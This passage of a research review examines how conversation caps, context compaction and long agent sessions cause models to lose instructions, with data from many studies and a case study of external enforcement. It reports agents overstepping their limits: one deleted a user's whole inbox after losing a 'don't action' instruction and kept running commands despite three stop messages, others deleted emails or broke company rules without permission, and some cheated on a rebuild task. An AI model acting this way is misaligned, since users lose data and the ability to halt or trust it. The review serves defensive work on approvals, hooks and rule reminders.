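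The result for summaries probably makes compaction look better than it is, because Huang and colleagues kept the user's own messages word for word, whereas compaction can summarise those too. None of the conversations lasted more than ten turns, so the experiment can't show what a summary loses after a hundred turns.

### Errors carried over from earlier replies

Removing history can also improve a reply. Huang and colleagues use the term context pollution for errors that arise when a model relies too heavily on its own earlier answers. In one conversation, a user asked for code for one method of data analysis and later for a different method. The model carried over a setting from the first method, which introduced a bug. It answered correctly when its earlier code was left out of the context.

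Claude Haiku 4.5 flagged context pollution in 14.3% of 729 replies by GPT-5.2, and at least once in 39.3% of 150 conversations. In the most common form, GPT-5.2 kept following the task or assumptions of an earlier reply after the user had asked for something else.

The researchers then replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length and had GPT-5.2 answer again. All 96 problems they retested disappeared, which suggests that the content of the earlier replies caused them, not the length of the context. This result may overstate the effect, because the researchers retested only replies with known problems, and some of those might have come out fine on a second attempt even with the original history.

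A limit on turns or tokens is crude because it removes useful replies along with misleading ones. Huang and colleagues trained a classifier to decide at each turn whether the model should receive its past replies. With GPT-5.2, this method produced replies at least as good as those with full history on 91.6% of turns, and it used 37.7% fewer tokens. The classifier was only moderately good at predicting which version the judge would prefer.

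### Instructions that arrive over several turns

People often explain what they want bit by bit. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested how this affects models' performance. They took complete instructions for six kinds of task, including writing code, querying databases and summarising documents, and had a simulated user reveal at most one piece of each instruction per turn. Across 15 models and more than 200,000 simulated conversations, average performance was 39% lower than when the model received the whole instruction in one message.

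Each model attempted each instruction ten times, which let the researchers separate ability from reliability. If $S$ is the set of scores from those attempts and $P_{90}$ and $P_{10}$ are its 90th and 10th percentiles, then

$$\text{aptitude} = P_{90}(S), \qquad \text{unreliability} = P_{90}(S) - P_{10}(S).$$

When models received a task's details over several messages instead of all at once, their aptitude (the score on good attempts) fell by 16% on average, and their unreliability (the gap between good and bad attempts) rose by 112%. Suppose a model's good attempts score 95 and its bad ones 70 when it gets everything at once. The average changes would lower those scores to about 80 and 27. The model can usually still do the task, but it goes badly wrong much more often. Laban and Hayashi found that models guessed at missing details, offered a full answer too early and then kept building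 on it.

A short turn cap would not prevent this, because GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini already became less reliable when the instruction was split across just two turns. Having many turns also doesn't cause the problem by itself. When the simulated user supplied a German document two sentences at a time, the same models translated it about as well as when they received it all at once. Each new pair of sentences left the earlier translation unchanged, whereas a new requirement can change an entire computer program.

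Those models are now old, but the problem persists. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, gave 414 similar tasks to eight models, which averaged 91.7% with a single message and 55.4% over several turns. These are the results for three of the commercial models, with the single-message score first:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 | Gemini 3.7 Flash |
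|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 96% → 93% | 97% → 88% | 99% → 99% |
| Mathematics | 95% → 77% | 95% → 65% | 97% → 73% |
| Database queries | 94% → 43% | 94% → 42% | 99% → 42% |
| Choosing tools and settings | 87% → 41% | 95% → 51% | 98% → 38% |

The gap has nearly disappeared in coding, which suggests that developers can close it elsewhere too. In *Found in Conversation*, Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) did so for mathematics in five small open-weight models. They trained each model to wait or ask for details when information was missing, then to match the answers it gave when one message contained everything. The trained models reached 92–100% of their original single-message scores. The smallest model got worse at answering single messages, but the other four largely kept that ability.

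This result weakens the argument in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) that larger models and better training can't close the gap alone because users leave out information the model needs. In these tests, the conversation contains all the information needed by the last turn. Laban and Hayashi showed this by listing the same pieces in one message, which preserved 95.1% of the original performance.

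It is hard to tell how large the gap is for real users. Many people would correct a model that guessed wrong, which the simulated users didn't do. But real people may also forget to mention something or change their minds. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) found that the accuracy of GPT-5.5 and three other models on math problems fell steadily as the user made more changes.

Simple recall holds up much better. Ma and Liu (2025), in *Quantifying Laziness, Decoding Suboptimality, and Context Degradation in Large Language Models*, gave models 12 facts and rules, then added 400–800 words of irrelevant text per turn. GPT-4o still recalled all 12 correctly after 142 turns, when the researchers stopped, and a DeepSeek model recalled all 12 after 200. A reset would have removed them all. The test was easier than it looks because GPT-4o often restated the facts in its replies, which kept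 recent copies near the end of the context. Still, the result is evidence against capping ordinary conversations on the assumption that models soon forget what users told them.

### When starting again helps

Laban and Hayashi's experiment also shows when a reset is worthwhile. They compared spreading instructions over several turns with two remedies: having the user restate everything at the end of the same conversation, and giving the model the full list of instructions in a new conversation.

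| Model | Spread over several turns | Restated in the same conversation | Full list in a new conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 50.4% | 66.5% | 84.4% |
| GPT-4o | 59.1% | 76.6% | 90.9% |

Restating the instructions raised the scores by 16–18 percentage points. Also removing the earlier failed attempts from the context added another 14–18. A reset can therefore be very useful to a user who restates everything, but a turn cap only resets the conversation and leaves the restating to the user.

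Laban and Hayashi advise users to ask the model to consolidate everything they have told it, then take the result to a new conversation. This request takes a turn, and without a counter like the one Bing had, users may reach the cap before they make it.

Software could write the list. Liu and colleagues had a second model rewrite the conversation as one complete request before the main model answered. GPT-5.2 scored 92.7% with complete instructions and 48.5% when they arrived in pieces, which rose to 72.6% with the rewriting. The rewriting model had guidelines drawn from earlier failures on the same kinds of task, which it wouldn't have for an unfamiliar request.

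An ordinary summary helped much less, raising GPT-4o-mini's average from 53.6% to 54.7% and lowering its score on database queries from 52.5% to 44.9%. Summaries did well in Huang and colleagues' experiment, but those replaced only the model's replies and kept every user requirement. The tasks also differed, since one missing condition can make a database query fail, while a slightly incomplete answer in an ordinary chat may still be good enough to tie.

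A summary can also preserve too much, including proposals the user rejected. In *You Changed Your Mind, The Model Didn't*, users sometimes proposed a change and then rejected it. In one example, GPT-5.6 Luna had to work out the difference in earnings between two people, one of whom earned $0.80 per task. The user suggested $0.90 and then withdrew the suggestion, but the model used $0.90 anyway. Four rejected proposals lowered the average accuracy of four models by 20.8 percentage points, compared with 8.1 points for four rounds of harmless clarification. Rejected proposals lowered accuracy even when the whole task fitted in a single message, so a summary for a new session should probably leave them out.

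### Revising a document across a cap

Suppose a charity worker uses a chatbot with a five-turn cap to revise a grant application. She pastes in her 1,000-word draft at turn one and sets an 800-word limit at turn two. At turn three she suggests moving the budget to the start, and at turn four she decides against it. At turn five she asks for a warmer opening, and the model writes a new first paragraph. She now wants the conclusion to match it.

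| | After a reset | With only the last exchange | With her messages and one-sentence summaries of replies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original draft | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| 800-word limit | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Rejected budget move | Lost | Lost | Kept |
| Wording of the new opening | Lost | Kept | Lost |

After a reset, a user revising an application has to paste in the current draft, repeat the word limit and explain what she wants. This takes a minute if she has been saving the changes in her own file; otherwise, she must piece the draft together from the old chat. She may also forget a requirement, such as the word limit, and get back an application that is 150 words too long.

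If the model sees only the last exchange, it has the new opening but no conclusion to revise. The summaries give it the original conclusion and the word limit, but a note that it "rewrote the opening in a warmer tone" doesn't contain the words it needs to match. It might also bring back the rejected budget idea. She would do better to give it the latest full draft and a short list of requirements that still apply, which is shorter than the full history and leaves out the budget idea. If the work takes 20 turns, she has to prepare this material three times under a five-turn cap, but a cap of 20 or 50 never interrupts her.

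### How many conversations a cap would interrupt

*ShareChat* (2025) describes 142,808 conversations from five AI services, with a median of two turns and a mean of 4.62. To estimate how many exceed a given cap, one can assume that the lengths follow a lognormal distribution, in which most values are small and a few are very large. For a median $m$ and a mean $\mu$, the share of conversations longer than $n$ turns is

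$$1 - \Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln(n/m)}{\sigma}\right), \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{2\ln(\mu/m)},$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the whole of ShareChat, $\sigma$ is about 1.29, and the share above five turns is $1 - \Phi(0.71)$, or 24%. The other rows of this table use the medians and means in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*.

| Conversations | Median turns | Mean turns | Over 5 turns | Over 20 turns | Over 50 turns |
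|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WildChat | 2 | 3.3 | 18% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| ShareChat, all services | 2 | 4.6 | 24% | 4% | 0.6% |
| ShareChat, ChatGPT only | 3 | 7.5 | 35% | 8% | 2% |
| ShareChat, Gemini only | 3 | 11.2 | 38% | 12% | 4% |

These estimates are rough because the medians are whole numbers and people may be more likely to share long conversations than short ones. *ShareChat* also gives WildChat's median as one turn, which would change the shares in the WildChat row to about 15%, 3% and 0.6%. However, the method's results are plausible where they can be checked. Using the medians in the table, it estimates that 0.6% of WildChat conversations and 2.5% of ShareChat conversations run over 25 turns. Microsoft's figure of about 1% with at least 50 messages falls between the two.

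Huang and colleagues found that 36.4% of later messages need no history. If the same share applies to ShareChat, a five-turn cap would remove history that the next message needs in about 15% of conversations (63.6% of the 24% it would interrupt). A 20-turn cap would do so in 2% to 3%. But under the same assumption, the 4% of conversations that exceed 20 turns would contain almost a third of all turns, so the harm would fall mostly on people who use the chatbot for the longest tasks.

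The right cap also depends on the product. *Signals, Evidence, and Context* gives a median of one turn for Perplexity, an AI search service, so a five-turn cap there would rarely matter. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) found a median of three user turns in 4,000 real customer-service chats, and 95% of the chats had about ten or fewer. A 20-turn cap on that service would interrupt fewer than one chat in 20.

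Limits on context would also leave most short chats intact. *ThoughtTrace* (2026) reports that nearly 60% of conversations in WildChat, and over 90% in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection, contain fewer than 1,000 tokens. In the paper's own newer collection, many conversations contain 2,000 to 5,000 tokens and some exceed 10,000. A limit of 10,000 tokens would keep most of these conversations whole, but would still leave enough room for many-shot attacks on weaker models.

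## Agents that work for hundreds of steps

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, for example by reading files, running commands or sending email. After each action, the software adds the result to the context and calls the model again. This loop continues until the model replies without using a tool. In a small example from Anthropic's developer documentation, a user asks Claude to fix some failing tests. Claude runs the tests, reads two files, edits one and reruns the tests, then reports that they pass. That takes four steps, or passes through the loop, and a larger job can take hundreds.

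A turn cap like Bing's would not restrict this work, because the user sent only one message. A cap on steps would, but it would probably stop the agent at a bad moment, since most of the value of a long task comes from finishing it. With a limit of two steps, the agent in Anthropic's example would have read the files and stopped before fixing anything. Stopping later can be worse, because an agent that has changed half of a set of connected files may leave the program more broken than it was.

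### Budgets, approvals and compaction

Developers do limit agents, mainly to control costs. Anthropic's toolkit for building agents has optional caps on steps and dollars spent, and Anthropic recommends a budget as a default for agents in production. The software checks spending only after each reply arrives, so an agent can exceed the cap by the cost of one reply, plus whatever its helper agents spend before they stop. Developers can also limit time. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave agents six or ten hours per test task in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*.

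A budget limits how many chances an agent has to make a mistake, but it applies equally to harmless and dangerous steps. An agent can delete a mailbox in a few steps, well within any budget that allows useful work. Approvals are better suited to this problem. A developer can let an agent read files freely, require a person's consent before it changes anything, and block some tools completely. Reviewing requests takes time, however, and someone who has to approve hundreds of them will probably stop reading them carefully.

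Long-running agents also rely on compaction. AWS's *Compaction* gives a default trigger of 150,000 tokens for Claude models, and an example in OpenAI's *Compaction* uses 200,000. *Slipstream* (2026) explains that agents often compact well before the window is full because models become less accurate as the context grows. So many agents already work under a context limit, even when their tasks have no length limit.

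The testing software described in UK AISI's *Compaction* keeps the system and input messages and summarises only the rest of the context. In other designs, the summary replaces everything, and Anthropic warns that specific instructions from early in the conversation may be lost.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue works on safety and alignment in Meta's superintelligence team. In February 2026 she asked OpenClaw, an agent that runs on the user's own computer, to check her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete. She added, "don't action until I tell you to." She wrote in a post, which Willison reproduced on his weblog, that this had worked well on a small trial inbox. Her real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and the agent lost her instruction. Fortune (2026) reported that it deleted the entire inbox.

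Yue called it a "rookie mistake", but if her trial inbox was too small to trigger compaction, her weeks of trials could not have revealed the problem. A deployer has to test an agent on tasks as long as those it will do in real use.

Her screenshot shows that she told the agent three times to stop between 6:01 and 6:03 pm while it kept running commands. She then ran to the computer, in her words, "like I was defusing a bomb". The loss of her first instruction doesn't explain why the agent continued after the later ones. Whatever the reason, users need a way to halt an agent without sending it another message.

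Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, recreated the situation with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They told it to suggest which emails to delete and wait for permission, compacted the context at 100,000 tokens, then sent a message such as "continue" that did not authorise any deletion. The agent deleted nothing before compaction in any of the 100 sessions, but in 30 of them it deleted emails without permission afterwards.

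Only 25 of the 100 summaries included the instruction. The agent deleted emails in two of those 25 sessions (8%) and in 28 of the other 75 (37%). When the researchers repeated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In at least one session, the agent received the repeated instruction alongside a summary that wrongly described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails.

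### How often instructions disappear

Wang and colleagues then tested 15 instructions of this kind in chats, tool use and online research. The compaction methods kept only 17% of them on average, but results varied widely. GPT-5.4-mini kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the summary prompt and the type of conversation. Summaries of shorter contexts kept many more instructions, reaching about 90% at 10,000 tokens in one tool-use test.

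The loss is smaller in real coding sessions. Salle and colleagues found that 81% of 269 user instructions from 44 sessions survived the next compaction. This average is higher partly because it includes feature requests. The summaries lost only 6.2% of those, compared with 36.8% of instructions about what the agent should not do or touch. An agent can often recover a feature request from the code it has written, but an instruction to leave a file alone may exist only in the conversation.

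Repeated compaction makes this worse, because each summary builds on the last one and nothing restores a rule once it has gone. If each compaction keeps a share $p$ of the remaining rules, the share left after $n$ compactions is

$$p^n.$$

Even if $p$ is 90%, only 59% of the rules remain after five compactions and 12% after 20. In *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026) applied the compaction prompt from Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to 20 real agent configurations. With Claude Sonnet 4.6 writing the summaries, 53% of safety rules survived one round and 10% survived five. If every round had kept 53% of the rules, about 4% would have survived five, so the later rounds removed a somewhat smaller share of the remaining rules on average. In normal use, Claude Code reloads rules stored in a CLAUDE.md file with every request, so these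 figures apply best to rules given only in conversation.

Task scores may not reveal that a summary has dropped constraints. In one of Salle and colleagues' tests, agents had to rebuild a program and were forbidden to copy the original, use the internet, or wrap the original in new code. The summaries lacked about one of these three rules after the first compaction and about two after the tenth, although the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.73. Yet the scores of the two models with million-token windows, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, barely changed with the compaction threshold. Some agents cheated, but they began before the first compaction, so the missing rules can't be why they started.

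*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) provides better evidence that losing a rule changes what agents do. Seven models received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and later a request that would break it. With the rule still in context, they never complied with the request. After one compaction, they complied in 30% of cases, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. In 81 compacted conversations that were checked, the models never broke the rule in the 18 where compaction had kept it, but broke it in 40% of the 63 where it had not.

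The 30% figure depends on very short summaries. When Chen varied their length, violations fell from 28% with 15-word summaries to 7% with 300-word ones. The model that writes the summary also mattered. GLM-5.1 broke the rules in 7% of cases with its own summaries and in 53% with DeepSeek's. A deployer who tests only the model that acts could miss that the summaries are causing the violations.

Training offers limited protection because a developer can train a model to follow general safety norms, such as not revealing secret keys, but not to know that one customer requires approval for purchases above $100. Compaction raised violations of company rules by 50 percentage points, but it raised violations of general safety norms, which models often follow without a reminder, by only six.

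### Forgetting without compaction

Models can also become less likely to follow instructions that are still in their context. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) tested models that received eight formatting rules at the start of a debugging task. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn five and 20% at turn 25, but it always included a required incident number. Gemma 4 31B's compliance hardly changed.

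Gamage's conclusion that prohibitions fade while requirements persist is too general. Mistral still followed three of the five prohibitions at least 87% of the time at turn 25. It may have kept using bullet points partly because its own earlier replies contained them. It is also unclear whether a rule about bullet points behaves like a rule about passwords.

Gamage proposes limiting sessions to a "safe turn depth", about 11 turns for Mistral. But the model already breaks the rule half the time at that point, so the cap would come far too late for a rule that protects private data. The amount of text in the context predicted failures better than the number of turns did, which suggests that a token limit would work better than a turn cap.

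### SafeHarness: a check outside the conversation

A deployer can also enforce a rule in software that does not depend on what the model remembers. *SafeHarness* (Xu, Shang and colleagues, 2026) does this for robot arms controlled by programs that a language model writes. The robot had to move an object without touching an obstacle. The prompt already forbade contact, and the model often mentioned the obstacle in its reasoning, but the arm usually hit it anyway.

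SafeHarness divides each movement into a route and a contact, the moment when the gripper picks up or releases the object. An image model first draws a box around the target and another around the obstacle. The language model then proposes a route, and separate software rejects it if the gripper or the object it holds would pass within 12 cm of the obstacle or less than 5 cm above it. The language model has to keep proposing routes until one passes, and the software repeats the check before each part of the movement. If the obstacle is next to the target, SafeHarness also chooses a clear direction for the gripper's approach or turns the gripper.

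The software stores the obstacle's position outside the conversation, so the check works the same at any context length. SafeHarness also limits how often the model can look at the route image, because repeated copies lengthen the context and add only redundant material.

The researchers ran 32 simulated tasks ten times each. These are the results with GPT-6 Astra:

| Version of the agent | Completed the task | Avoided the obstacle | Did both |
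|---|---|---|---|
| Tools and stored skills only | 50.0% | 34.4% | 18.8% |
| With the contact method | 56.9% | 49.4% | 39.4% |
| With route planning and checks | 74.4% | 80.0% | 64.4% |
| Full SafeHarness | 81.2% | 91.9% | 78.1% |

A stronger model did not solve the problem by itself. Without SafeHarness, the older GPT-5.5 completed the task safely 31.3% of the time, more often than GPT-6 Astra. In 20 trials of each of two tasks on a real robot arm, SafeHarness raised GPT-5.5's rate of avoiding obstacles from 45.0% to 82.5%.

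Xu and colleagues argue that a rule stated only in the prompt becomes less reliable as the context grows, but they did not vary the length of the context. They attribute the collisions to poor planning, since the model could restate the rule and then break it. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about forgetting, but much better evidence that outside enforcement helps whether a model forgets a rule or fails to act on it. Some of the gain probably comes from help with planning, because task completion rose too. The remaining collisions show that the accuracy of a check's measurements limits how well it works, and this check relies on approximate positions.

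### Three remedies for a forgotten instruction

Yue could have split her inbox into batches and started a new session for each, with the instruction at the top. With small enough batches, compaction would never have happened. But the agent could not have compared emails across batches, and someone would have had to start each session. Software can automate this by giving parts of a task to helper agents, each with its own context, but every helper needs to receive the rules. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that dividing agents' knowledge uniformly separated rules from the material they covered in 93% of cases, by their measure. Copying each safety rule into every part it applied to reduced this to zero.

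Compacting earlier is a poor substitute for a shorter task. Each summary covers less text, which helps, but the agent needs more of them. Wang and colleagues did not measure which effect matters more over a whole session.

Restating the instruction takes few tokens and doesn't shorten the task. In Chen's experiment, software stored the rule separately and put it back after every compaction. This used about 47 tokens and reduced violations from 30% to zero, and the agents still completed 99% of permitted actions. Users don't have to mark their rules themselves. Wang and colleagues had a small model read each user message and add any lasting instruction to a list, which kept 90–95% of these instructions. OpenAI's safety summaries similarly keep a warning separate from the rest of a chat. However, the 13 sessions with deletions after a reminder show that a model can disobey an instruction that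 is still in its context.

Enforcement outside the model is the safest choice for actions that are hard to undo. Anthropic's toolkit supports hooks, which are developer-written code that runs outside the context and can stop an action before it happens. A hook could have blocked every deletion until Yue confirmed it. Read-only access to the mailbox would have been even simpler, since the agent only needed to make suggestions.

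The developer has to turn the rule into a test that software can apply. That is easy for a spending limit or a list of approved recipients. But a bad test can block legitimate work or miss another way of doing what the rule forbids, such as deleting email through a general command instead of the delete tool. Instructions such as "keep the changes small" or "ask me if the request seems odd" are much harder to turn into tests, so the deployer still has to rely on restating them and keeping tasks short.
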